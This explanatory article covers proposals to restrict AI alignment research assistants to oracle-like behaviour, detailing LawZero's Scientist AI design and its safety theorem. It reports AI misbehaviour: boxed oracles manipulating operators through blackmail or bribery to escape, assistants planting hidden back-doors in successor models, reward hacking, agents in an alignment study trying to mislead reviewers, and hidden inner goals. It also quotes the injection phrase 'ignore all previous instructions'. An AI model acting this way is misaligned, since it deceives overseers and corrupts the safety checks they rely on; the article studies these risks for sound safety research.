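# Proposals to restore oracle-style restrictions on AI alignment research assistants

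## What are oracle restrictions, and why bring them back?

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that can act on the world only by answering questions. People decide what to do with the answers. An agent is an AI system that chooses a series of actions to reach a goal, for example by running code and reacting to the result. The difference has little to do with capability, since a very capable system could be an oracle and many limited programs are agents.

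Oracle restrictions are limits that move a system towards the oracle end of that range. The proposals would apply them to AI systems that help with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Capabilities research, by contrast, aims to make AI systems more able, whatever people use them for. The leading AI companies now do much of both kinds of research with agents that write code and run experiments. Some researchers would rather have assistants that have no goals of their own, or that do only part of the work. They disagree with the companies about how much safer such assistants would be and how much they would slow the research.

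### The early oracle proposals

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) observed that there is no strong reason to expect machine intelligence to stop at the human level. A system well beyond that level would have great power to shape the future according to its goals, even if those goals were flawed. Giving such a system good goals had turned out considerably harder than people expected, so they examined the more modest option of letting the system only answer questions.

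An oracle is usually pictured as a system in a box. Its operators cut it off from networks and machinery and leave one channel open for its answers. Even a perfect box has that channel, and answers change what people do. A system that understood its operators well enough might get them to give it more control, for example by feigning goodwill or by blackmail or bribery. It might also give answers whose side effects eventually led to its release. *Thinking inside the box* reviews various methods of control and concludes that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges.

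Most of that trouble depends on the system having a goal that its answers could serve, and that goal can sound harmless. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an oracle that maximises the long-term accuracy of its predictions. A good strategy for such an oracle would be to make the world more predictable.

So it matters how an oracle works internally. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a summary of the passage on oracles in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an oracle might be a tool with nothing agent-like about it or a rational agent whose only permitted action is to answer. The two could look identical from outside. Bostrom divides safeguards into motivation selection, which shapes a system's goals, and capability control, which limits what it can do whatever its goals are. The recent proposals for research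 assistants still divide roughly the same way.

### What the companies plan

OpenAI and Anthropic are instead working to automate research. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would work on deep learning and alignment under human supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has already reached its intermediate goal of a "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) argues that as AI does more of the work of building AI, automating alignment research becomes more important for helping safety research keep up. The post presents a study of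 the same title by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in which AI agents proposed, coded and tested fixes for ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models.

### How an assistant could corrupt its successor

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, sketches how such a plan would run over several generations. Many copies of the current agent, N, work with human researchers on ways to align its successor, N+1. Together they also estimate the probability that N+1 is not scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy N+1, which then joins the workforce studying N+2. People hand over more of the work each time. The plan requires that the first agent is not scheming, because the evidence about each later agent comes partly from the one before it.

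That dependence is the main reason for restricting the assistant. Bengio and colleagues want AI to help work out whether anyone can build a superintelligent agent (one more intelligent than humans) that is assuredly safe, and if so, how. They argue that an untrusted agent might fool people into building something that advances the agent's own goals, for example by proposing "code with back-doors that we are not able to detect". A back-door is a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers and that ordinary tests are likely to miss.

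The argument holds only if the assistant has a goal its developers did not intend, its work feeds into the successor's training or into the tests that clear the successor for use, and the resulting flaw gets past whoever checks the work. The damage would then extend beyond one model, because the successor helps build the next.

The unintended goal is the hardest of these to establish for present systems. One suspected source is outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its final result, such as passing a test, regardless of the steps it took. A model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the intended task, which is called reward hacking. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) think this training can also produce goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They also suspect ordinary training on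 human text, because a model that learns to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation.

There is plenty of evidence of reward hacking. Bowkis and colleagues cite a finding that Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, by default tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. But cheating on a test is very different from planting a back-door. The study by Chen and colleagues comes a little closer, because their agents were doing alignment research when they cheated. Monitoring confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods. In 26 of these, the agent had merely re-run the same model in the hope of a luckier score. Eight involved an attempt to mislead the reviewer. One agent planned to build training prompts the way a sycophancy benchmark builds its own, and reasoned that it could pass this off as a generic pattern if it varied the wording enough.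 None of those eight reached the top three on its leaderboard. So agents have tried to mislead reviewers during real alignment work, but they did it to get a better score on the task at hand, and they wrote out their plans where a monitor could read them.

One reply to the argument is that the assistant's goals matter less when an objective test checks its work. Chen and colleagues consider known alignment failures comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark measures whether a fix works, so no fallible person has to judge it. This is a fair point about honest mistakes and crude cheating, but it is weaker against a back door, since a behaviour that nothing in the benchmark triggers would leave the score unchanged. The same study also tested a small version of the successor case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The winning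 set held about 2,400 examples, few enough for people to read through. In the main experiments, though, the agents produced far more methods than a person could check by re-running them.

Bowkis and colleagues set sabotage aside and argue that even agents with no hidden objective could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments. Training on human approval favours work that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. Removing an assistant's goals would not by itself fix this, though an assistant that learned from something other than approval might make fewer of these errors.

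### Six steps of an alignment project

How much harm an assistant could do, by design or by accident, depends on which parts of the research it handles. One example is research on reducing sycophancy, a model's habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Sycophancy was one of the ten failures that Chen and colleagues studied, using a small open model called Qwen3.5-2B. A project to reduce it has six steps.

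1. Propose a hypothesis. Perhaps the model will stop giving way if it trains on the answers it gives to the same questions when no user has voiced an opinion. (The agents in the study were fond of this family of ideas: 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on non-sycophantic answers of its own.)
2. Design an experiment. Someone has to choose the model, the training data, the comparison and the tests. The study used one set of sycophancy benchmarks for developing cures and kept another back, in which the user goes on pushing over several turns, to see whether a cure carried over. It also tested general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, because a cure that ruins the model is no use.
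3. Write the code that builds the training examples, trains the model and scores it.
4. Run it. Each attempt in the study took roughly half an hour of training on a single H200, a chip made for data centres.
5. Analyse the data. For each benchmark the study computed the share of the possible improvement that a cure achieved, (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline), where the baseline is the original model's score and 1 is perfect. A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a cure that leaves any one benchmark no better than before scores zero.
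6. Judge what it shows about safety. Has the model become more truthful, or has it learned to contradict people whenever a question looks like a test? Would the cure survive in a larger model, or after months of further training? Should anyone release a model on the strength of it?

In the study, agents proposed, coded and ran the experiments, and a separate program scored the results. People chose the failures, benchmarks and scoring rule beforehand, and they also drew the conclusions.

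Some research steps are easier to check than others. Bowkis and colleagues place research tasks on a scale from crisp, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer, to fuzzy, where the criteria are unclear and reasonable experts may differ. Writing code is near the crisp end, while judging what a result shows about safety is among the fuzziest tasks. But even crisp steps involve small judgements that are easy to miss. For example, if an agent writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", the code may run perfectly, but the filename can reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

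The sixth step also separates alignment research from capabilities research. A team can improve a model's mathematics by training it, scoring it on problems, adjusting the training and repeating. But researchers cannot safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious damage just to see whether it would misbehave. They have to infer this from substitutes, such as benchmarks and tests on weaker models.

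*Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) divides the field differently, into empirical research, conceptual research on what to aim for and how to measure it, and direct work on making particular systems more aligned. The six steps fit empirical research best. Conceptual research comes in mainly when someone proposes a hypothesis or interprets a result, and the sycophancy project becomes direct work once a developer applies the fix to a model it intends to release. Cotton-Barratt separates the types partly because subtle misalignment in the automated system could do more damage in some than in others.

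### Where a restriction can sit

Developers can restrict how they train the system, what it can do when someone uses it, or which of the six steps it performs. A classic oracle suggests all three restrictions, so they are easy to confuse, but each can exist without the others. A developer could train a model heavily on outcomes and then restrict its use to a text window. Or a developer could train a model to have no goals and then place it inside a scaffold, which is code that calls the model, passes its output on and may connect it to tools. If the scaffold repeatedly prompts the model for what an agent would do next, carries out the answer and feeds back the result, the combination is an agent. Bengio and colleagues list this as one way a user could turn the design they propose into an agent, deliberately or by accident. Similarly, a system that hands over only a hypothesis could still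 be an agent that searches the literature on its own for hours to produce it.

The same paper's account of agency helps explain why any one of these restrictions might help. It describes three properties, each a matter of degree: affordances (the range of actions open to a system), goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others), and intelligence. Bengio and colleagues claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would therefore prevent most kinds of loss of control. Restrictions on training aim to reduce goal-directedness. Restrictions on use reduce affordances, and restrictions on steps reduce them within a project. Lowering intelligence is the least attractive choice for a research assistant because it would make the assistant worse at research.

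The main designs are Scientist AI and process supervision. Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, and the research organisation LawZero is now developing it. Process supervision means training or checking a system on each step of its work instead of on the final result.

| Design | What it restricts | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | Training and use | It estimates how likely statements are to be true, and its training never rewards it for what its answers bring about. |
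| Assistant under process supervision | Training | It may do any of the six steps, but its training rewards steps that look sound to a checker, whatever the final result. |
| Hypothesis-only assistant | Steps | It suggests explanations and experiments; people decide on the experiments and run them. |
| Assistant without outcome-based reinforcement learning | Training | It may write code and use tools, but no part of its training rewarded it for final results. |

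These designs address different parts of the argument about a corrupted successor. Scientist AI and the assistant without outcome-based reinforcement learning are meant to stop the unintended goal from forming. Process supervision is meant to stop training from rewarding harmful shortcuts that happen to produce good results. A hypothesis-only assistant could still have bad goals, but it would write none of the code that trains the successor. It could still do some harm by proposing a misleading hypothesis.

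The phrase "restoring oracle restrictions" describes what these designs have in common. Few authors use it, and the designs do not come from a single movement. The Scientist AI papers do cite the oracle literature as a predecessor. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues noted that an AI that only answers queries is not a new idea, and asked how their system could avoid the known problems with it. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues also explain that earlier work tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence with whatever preferences it had acquired, whereas they propose to train the system in containment from the start, so that it is highly unlikely to develop preferences at all.

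## How would a Scientist AI predict without acting?

A person using a Scientist AI would submit a statement and get back the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", with the answer 0.05. The design is meant to ensure that nothing in training could teach the system to choose its numbers for their effects on the people who read them.

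Bengio and colleagues describe the current Scientist AI proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Software first rewrites raw text as records of who said what. A neural network, the Predictor, learns from these records to estimate probabilities. A scaffold then releases or withholds each estimate.

Bengio and colleagues' 2025 proposal split the work between a world model, which would generate theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which would use those theories to answer questions. They suggested training with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, which learn to sample objects in proportion to a score. If the objects are theories and the score is how probable each one is given the data, the network produces likely theories often and unlikely ones occasionally. In the 2026 version, a single network estimates every probability, and a helper called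 the Explainer generates explanations for it to score. GFlowNets are now optional. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 study that used them as an early implementation, but any training method that met their requirements would work.

### Recording who said what

The rewriting stage, called contextualization, is easiest to follow with a single sentence. Bengio and colleagues take one from the website of the Flat Earth Society: "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²". (This is how some believers in a flat Earth explain falling objects without gravity.)

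The first phase of a language model's training would adjust its weights to make each next word in the sentence slightly more probable. Predicting this text correctly would count as much as predicting a physics textbook. When Bengio appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in spring 2026, the interviewer pointed out that today's assistants reject the claim that the Earth is flat. Bengio agreed, but argued that models still pick up errors that most people share, such as common social biases.

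Contextualization would turn the sentence into a record that this claim appeared in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ in 2025, and the Predictor would receive that record instead. The record is true even though the claim is false. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a communication act, and most of the training data would take this form. Even "Hello!" can be recorded as the fact that a certain person said hello.

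A much smaller part of the data would use a second form, factual syntax, for direct measurements, the output of programs that someone has run, and proven statements. Hypotheses would use it too. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" can appear in factual syntax as a statement that may or may not be true, and a user would later ask about it in the same form. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the verified facts matter less for their content than for teaching the Predictor this syntax. Most of these facts would come from mathematics, computing and science. Bengio and colleagues hope the Predictor could then handle factual statements about psychology or politics, where almost all the data consists of people's claims, but they treat that transfer as an assumption that still needs testing.

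The paper gives requirements for contextualization but no algorithm, and some cases remain unclear. LawZero offers "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. But researchers directly measured only how many smokers and non-smokers fell ill, and under the paper's rules a published scientific theory counts as a communication act. The paper's example of factual syntax, "The Earth orbits the Sun", is not a direct measurement either. These two statements are uncontroversial, but whoever runs the process has to decide how much of science to enter as fact, and training would treat every such entry as true.

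Bengio expects a small percentage of errors to do little damage. He also agreed with his interviewer that an early version could use existing language models to label the text and pick out uncontroversial facts, with some human oversight. That seems a practical way to start, though these models' errors might be biased in one direction, which would be worse than random errors.

### What the Predictor estimates

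Once the data is in this form, the Predictor learns to answer queries. Its output, written Q(y | x), is an estimate of the probability that statement y is true if statement x is true. The target is the Bayesian posterior, meaning the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs and all the evidence:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here D_n is the dataset of n records, and P_0 is the prior, or starting beliefs, over possible causal models of the world. Each model is a set of rules for how some facts cause others. The prior gives more weight to models with shorter descriptions.

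A simplified example with invented probabilities shows how the Flat Earth sentence would count as evidence. Suppose things fall either because the ground accelerates upward or because a round Earth attracts them, and that both explanations start out equally likely. Dropped objects behave much the same way under both, so they leave the odds unchanged. But instruments measure a slightly stronger pull at the poles (about 9.83 m/s²) than at the equator (9.78). If this pattern is 1,000 times more probable when a round Earth attracts things, the odds become 1,000 to 1 against the accelerating ground, which gives it a probability of about 0.1%.

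If a Scientist AI's data includes a Flat Earth Society FAQ saying that the Earth is flat, that record barely changes the estimated probability that the claim is true, because the society would probably publish it either way. A thousand copies on similar websites would hardly change the estimate either, because the existence of a group with this belief explains them all. A source that rarely makes false claims would count for more, which is why each record keeps its author, venue and date.

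No computer could do this sum over every possible causal model, so the Predictor learns to approximate the result. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective J that is zero when the Predictor's answers match the posterior on every query, and positive otherwise. They do not choose a single formula for J. They also do not want to start from an existing language model, because their argument assumes that the Predictor trains only on contextualized data.

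Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers are calibrated and do not depend on the effects those answers will have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong, because thin or misleading evidence will make the posterior inaccurate, and even a perfectly trained Predictor would reproduce that error.

A language model also produces probabilities, but for the next piece of text. After "The Earth is constantly accelerating", it may give "upward" a high probability because the sentence usually continues that way. Bengio accepts that language models probably represent internally what is true, because this helps them predict text. But when a user asks such a model a question, it answers as some kind of person would. Factual syntax would let the user ask whether a claim is true.

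Changing the format need not lose a language model's knowledge. Bengio and colleagues point out that one can recover next-word predictions by asking the Predictor about a suitable statement, such as "this text continues with the word *upward*". They therefore argue that a well-trained Predictor would have to hold the same information as a language model trained on the same text. The argument is about what is possible in principle, and they have not shown that current training methods would produce such a Predictor.

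### How the Explainer helps

Almost nothing in the data directly establishes whether most claims are true, but the Explainer is meant to make the Predictor form estimates about them anyway. During training, the Explainer proposes latent statements, which might explain a record but which nobody has observed to be true or false. Whenever the record is a communication act that makes a claim, one of the proposed statements must be that the claim is true.

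For the FAQ sentence, the Explainer would have to propose the claim "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward". It might also propose that the authors reject gravity, or that members of the society reinforce one another's beliefs. The Predictor gives each of these a probability, and training adjusts the probabilities so that together they explain the record and fit the rest of the data. Unlike a language model, which learns to write the sentence, the Predictor therefore learns why someone might have written it.

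The Explainer can also help after training. The Predictor can answer a query in one pass, which Bengio and colleagues compare to quick, intuitive thinking. Or the Explainer can propose intermediate statements, and the system averages over whether they are true. Suppose a quick pass puts the accelerating Earth at 3%. The Explainer then proposes z, "Gravity is stronger at the poles than at the equator". If the Predictor gives z a probability of 99%, and puts the accelerating Earth at 0.1% when z is true and 10% when it is false, the average is

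0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.10 ≈ 0.002

or about 0.2%. In practice the Explainer would sample several sets of statements, and the system would average the results. It could also show the statements to the user as an explanation.

Language models also write out their reasoning, usually called a chain of thought. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio objects that this reasoning only has to look good and lead to an answer that passes the test, so the steps need not support the conclusion. In a Scientist AI, each step would have its own probability, which would be used to calculate the answer, and a user could query any step separately. This applies only to beliefs that the system can put into words, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the network might have others.

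The Explainer is also the part most obviously useful to a researcher, because it proposes hypotheses. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists hypothesis generation, including for AI safety research, among the intended uses.

### What consequence-invariance rules out

A system that predicts accurately can still steer events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to forecast the result. He can ensure that he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. A Predictor could similarly influence events through its answers if training rewarded it for how its forecasts turned out.

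The rule against this is consequence-invariance. In its simplest form, no part of training may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of what its answers lead to, or what someone expects or wants them to lead to. This applies to the objective, the way the weights change, and the choice between saved versions, so developers could not pick the version whose forecasts had done best after release.

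Several common kinds of reinforcement learning break this rule:

- Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards an answer for its effect on the person who rates it. This is how most assistants learn to be agreeable, and it may be one reason they flatter users.
- Outcome-based reinforcement learning on agents breaks it because the rewarded result is a consequence of the model's own actions.
- Rewarding a forecaster for its accuracy over the coming year breaks the rule too, even though accuracy is what the designers want. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that earlier work on oracles had assumed this kind of training.

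The rule permits some reinforcement learning, although Bengio once showed a group of reinforcement learning researchers a slide that read only "Reinforcement learning is evil". The Predictor may learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next. It may also train on questions about the future, including questions about harm and about the effects of its own answers. Training on these questions penalises it only for departing from the posterior, not for the events themselves. Developers may also reward a learned component that chooses when to use a tool, as long as the reward is for better predictions on the fixed data. They can add observations made after release to the dataset for a later version.

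To follow the rule in practice, Bengio and colleagues suggest splitting the objective into a part that explains past data and a part that forecasts the future. The forecasts use the explanations, but forecast errors cannot change the explanations, so the system could not come to favour an explanation because of what its forecasts lead to.

They also give a stricter, mathematical version of the rule. Training must treat the Predictor the same way if possible futures that are indistinguishable under the prior are swapped with one another while the past stays the same. Training that favoured one of these futures over another would fail this test.

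In their example, a point moves along a number line one step at a time. The chance that it steps right equals the probability the system has just predicted, as long as that prediction is between 1/4 and 3/4. Every prediction in that range is therefore correct, so accuracy alone cannot determine which one the system makes. A system that aimed to bring the point to +5 could predict 3/4 whenever the point was to the left of +5 and 1/4 whenever it was to the right.

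In this toy world left and right are mirror images, so a consequence-invariant Predictor has to treat them that way. Let b(z) be its prediction minus 1/2 when the point is at z, so that a positive value pushes the point to the right. The symmetry requires

b(−z) = −b(z)

and hence b(0) = 0. But steering towards +5 needs a push to the right at 0, so b(0) would have to be positive. The symmetry excludes it. It does not exclude steering towards 0, because pushing inward equally from both sides is itself symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues note this gap, and they do not analyse how many useful symmetries of this kind the real world has.

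The stricter rule applies to the training process because a half-trained Predictor will inevitably make lopsided errors. Compliance with the rule is also hard to verify by watching a system's behaviour. Bengio and colleagues expect that developers could build compliance into the objective instead, but they have not yet shown that splitting the objective is enough. Their safety theorem addresses whether the rule would keep hidden goals from forming.

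### Deciding whether to release an answer

A Predictor whose answers don't depend on their consequences would tell a poisoner as readily as a doctor whether a recipe works. The last stage is therefore a guardrail, a check that the scaffold runs before it releases an answer. The designers first describe a harmful event H in ordinary language. The scaffold then queries the same Predictor twice, once for the probability of H if the scaffold releases the answer and once for the probability if it doesn't.

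It compares the two on a scale of log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)), and the guardrail computes

Δ = log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld

If Δ reaches a threshold α, the scaffold returns the symbol "noprediction" instead of a number.

Suppose releasing an answer would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%. The log-odds are ln(0.001 / 0.999) ≈ −6.91 before and ln(0.01 / 0.99) ≈ −4.60 after, so Δ is about 2.3. The scaffold would withhold the answer if α = 1 but release it if α = 3.

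The log-odds scale makes the test strict about rare harms. A rise from 50% to 50.9% adds the same 0.9 percentage points but gives a Δ of only about 0.04. A rise from one in a million to one in 100,000 also gives a Δ of 2.3, although the harm remains very unlikely. A low threshold could therefore block many answers that carry little absolute risk. This might affect alignment researchers more than most users, since they often have to ask how a system could deceive people or escape monitoring.

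LawZero illustrates the guardrail with a user who asks whether certain steps will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps will work. It then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause one of the harms on the designers' list, and the scaffold returns "noprediction". LawZero does not say how likely the harm would be if the system withheld the figure. If that probability were 1%, Δ would be about 3.7.

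The Flat Earth sentence, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward", would pass the scaffold's check more easily. The true probability of harm would hardly depend on the answer, so Δ would be close to zero and the scaffold would release the answer of 0.2%.

Language-model assistants learn to refuse dangerous requests during training, and companies often add separate classifiers that screen inputs and outputs. In a Scientist AI, the refusal would be a line of ordinary code with a threshold that anyone with access could inspect. But the harm estimate would still come from the Predictor, so underestimating harm would weaken the guardrail.

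The threshold also applies to each answer separately. With α = 1, ten answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.5 would all pass. If the increases add up, the probability of harm goes from 0.1% to about 13%. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest a total risk budget for a series of answers, but leave the details to whoever builds the system. They also assume that silence is the safe choice, but it may not be, for example in a medical emergency.

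Some answers change their own chances of being right. If a forecast of a fuel shortage leads people to stockpile, the forecast makes the shortage more likely. The scaffold is supposed to look for a probability that is still correct after its release. If announcing a probability q makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.5q, the only consistent answer is q = 0.4. Sometimes several answers are consistent, as when voters would elect whichever candidate the system predicted would win. The scaffold then has to choose among them by an explicit rule that people can audit, such as choosing the one with the lowest predicted harm.

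The scaffold may also search for documents or run other tools, but anything it finds must be contextualized first. A web page containing the words "ignore all previous instructions" would reach the Predictor only as a record that somebody wrote them. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect some resistance to such attacks, though an attacker might still fool the software that does the contextualizing.

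### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero does not appear to have published any test results for a Scientist AI. In late November 2026, its research page listed one experimental paper, which was about existing language models. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters during one sentence of a text, then asked the models which sentence it was. The models identified it easily, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances was dropout, which developers sometimes use during training, so a model might be able to notice that it is in training. This is a reason for caution in testing ordinary language models, but it is not evidence about the Predictor.

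Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train a model of under 10 billion parameters from scratch with the new objective and data format, and compare it with an open model of the same size trained on the same data. In the other, it would fine-tune a larger existing model in the same way, then track whether deceptive behaviour falls and the model keeps its abilities. The larger model would be more useful, but the mathematical argument would not cover it.

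The team had already found that most of the open models it tried lost points on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had trained them too closely to those benchmarks. A drop in scores after fine-tuning would therefore not show that the Scientist AI method had made a model less capable. Bengio gave no figures for the losses.

LawZero's first product will probably be a guardrail for other companies' models. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported that LawZero had about 40 staff in July and had not decided what it would eventually sell. That same month, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia would donate computing resources for training and evaluating the main components at scale. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first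 working products in 2027.

A full-scale Scientist AI is further off. Bengio expects training one to cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size, because it could use the same network designs and nearly the same raw text. For a leading model, that means billions of dollars. When he spoke to 80,000 Hours, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for more.

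## Does the Scientist AI's safety argument hold?

Consequence-invariance means that training never rewards a Predictor for steering events. But training starts from a network with random weights and improves it gradually, so any real Predictor will only approximate the Bayesian posterior. Some imperfect Predictors would be dangerous, and Bengio and colleagues try to show that training is very unlikely to produce one. Their proof is short and valid, but it implies a small risk only if dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with and training does not make them much more common, and nobody has measured either.

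The paper defines a Predictor as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a harm by more than a limit, compared with a system that never answered. The designers choose both the harm and the limit. The paper's examples include a system that escapes human oversight and one that helps a single actor gain too much money, computing power or political influence.

### The argument in three steps

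The argument covers harms that a single mistake is unlikely to cause. Suppose a Predictor screens a mental-health chatbot's replies, and the harm is severe psychological damage to many initially healthy users. One bad reply would rarely cause this. The chatbot would have to harm users gradually over many conversations, and the Predictor would have to keep rating its replies as safe.

Bengio and colleagues then argue that Predictors which make all these errors are rare at every level of training loss. The loss measures how far a Predictor's answers are from the posterior. Predictors with the same loss are about equally wrong overall, but their errors can fall anywhere, and most errors would have nothing to do with the chatbot's users. To give a sense of scale, Bengio and colleagues suppose that the harm takes 100 wrong safety judgements for each of 100 users, and that 1% of Predictors make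 any particular one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the fraction of Predictors making all 10,000 would be

0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio (2025) makes this point with the game of Go in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on the same research. If only one move in 100 is good enough and a player must make 100 good moves, random play succeeds with probability 10^−200.

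The last step of the argument is that training does not push towards the dangerous Predictors. A Go program can find winning moves because its training rewards winning. A Predictor's training only compares its answers with the posterior, so nothing in it directly indicates which Predictors would cause harm, and it could favour the harmful ones only by accident.

### The bound

Theorem 5.26 puts these steps together. It sorts all possible Predictors into narrow bands by their training loss. Then, at every point in training,

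probability that the Predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Before training, some fraction of the randomly initialised Predictors in each band is dangerous, and R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is an upper bound on the factor by which training can increase the dangerous fraction in any band.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are three bands, and the dangerous fractions before training are 1 in 10 billion, 1 in 5 billion and 1 in a billion. R_shell is then 1 in a billion. If training makes dangerous Predictors at most 1,000 times more common within a band, the chance of ending up with one is at most 1 in a million. If the factor is 100 million, the limit rises to 10%. At a billion it reaches 100%, which makes the theorem uninformative.

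The proof is short. The overall chance of a dangerous Predictor is the average of the chances in each band, weighted by how often training lands in that band. Each of those chances is at most C_bad × R_shell, so their average is too.

C_bad is at least 1 whenever any dangerous Predictors exist, because the limit must also hold at the start, before training has changed anything. The limit can therefore be small only if R_shell is small, and C_bad measures how much training might undo that. Bengio and colleagues state that neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. They offer structural reasons for expecting favorable values of both, but have not established such values for any specific harm.

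### How rare are dangerous Predictors?

The figure of 10^−20,000 depends on the errors being independent. Bengio and colleagues call it illustrative and note that the theorem does not assume independence. But the errors could be correlated, because a single network gives all the answers using the same weights. A network that had never learned that gradual flattery can do harm might misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason. If one Predictor in 1,000 had this blind spot, the dangerous fraction would be about 1 in 1,000, no matter how many replies the harm required.

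The Scientist AI proposal acknowledges that a systematic error of this kind would make a Predictor dangerous. It argues that such errors should be rare because they would tend to conflict with other things the Predictor has to get right, such as paraphrases of the same claim and statements that follow from it. That seems plausible for crude errors, but less clear for subtle ones that the training data barely covers.

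An appendix to the paper makes the rarity argument more precise. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with d dimensions, roughly one for each question, of which m matter for the harm. In the simplest case, where every direction is equally likely, a typical Predictor has a share m/d of its total squared error on the harmful questions. The probability that this share reaches some larger value v is at most

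exp[−(d/2) × D(v, m/d)]

where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart the two shares are.

With d = 1,000,000 and m = 100, which are also invented values, the typical share is 0.01%. If a Predictor were dangerous only when at least 10% of its error fell on the harmful questions, fewer than 1 in 10^129,000 would be dangerous. If 0.02% were enough, the limit would be about 4 in a billion, and a C_bad of 250 million would cancel it. So a huge number of possible questions does not guarantee a tiny risk. The result also depends on how concentrated the errors have to be for a Predictor to be dangerous, which no one has measured.

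Real networks will not make errors in every direction equally often, and the appendix has a separate term for this. That term could be large if shared weights tie many answers together. Bengio and colleagues also warn that harmful errors could stop being rare if they barely affect the loss. Their design gives questions about harm a guaranteed weight in training, which is meant to prevent this.

### Could a goal arise anyway?

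An inner optimizer is a process inside a trained network that chooses outputs to serve a goal nobody trained the network to have. A Predictor containing one might do well in training by answering almost everything accurately, and give false answers only in the few cases that matter to the optimizer's goal.

Bengio and colleagues reply that it doesn't matter where the false answers come from, because the Predictor still has to misjudge many safety questions in a coordinated way to cause the harm. Those errors raise its loss, and the pattern is rare among Predictors with the same loss. The Predictor also keeps no memory between queries, so it can't carry out plans that depend on remembering earlier answers.

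This is a good reply if the goal appears by pure chance, but a weaker one if the goal comes along with something useful. A Predictor has to forecast people who plan and deceive, so it may well develop internal machinery for planning. Networks with that machinery might be more likely to end up with goals of their own, and then C_bad could be large even though training never rewarded harm. The paper acknowledges this possibility, says that any such effect would have to come through ordinary features like capability or fit to the data, and predicts that it will be small. An inner optimizer also would not necessarily need memory, since the same weights can apply the same goal to every query.

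The paper also has a fallback argument that doesn't assume a limit on C_bad. With enough computing power, the Predictor should approach the posterior itself, which is safe if the guardrail works well enough for a perfect Predictor. However, this argument doesn't establish how safe a Predictor is after any given amount of training.

The 2025 version of the proposal had a simpler argument against hidden goals. It gave each theory of the world a prior probability that halves with every extra bit needed to describe it. If two theories explain the data equally well, but one also contains a hidden goal that takes 10 bits to describe, that theory starts out 2^10 = 1,024 times less probable. If the goal does not help to explain anything, further evidence will never make that theory as probable as the other.

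The argument works for theories that a system compares with one another, but a hidden goal would be a property of the network that does the comparing. The 2026 paper uses a prior over causal models of the world and a separate distribution over networks at the start of training. To apply the ten-bit argument to networks, researchers would need to show that training penalises complexity at a similar rate and that a network with a hidden goal is more complex. A network that already models planners might need very little extra complexity to become a planner. The ten-bit factor of 1,024 is also modest by the standards of the theorem, since a C_bad of about 1,000 would cancel it.

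### Knowledge the system cannot put into words

A network may represent information internally that it never reports. Getting it to report that information is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. If a Predictor had only learned to answer as a person would, it might report a low risk while another part of the network represented the danger.

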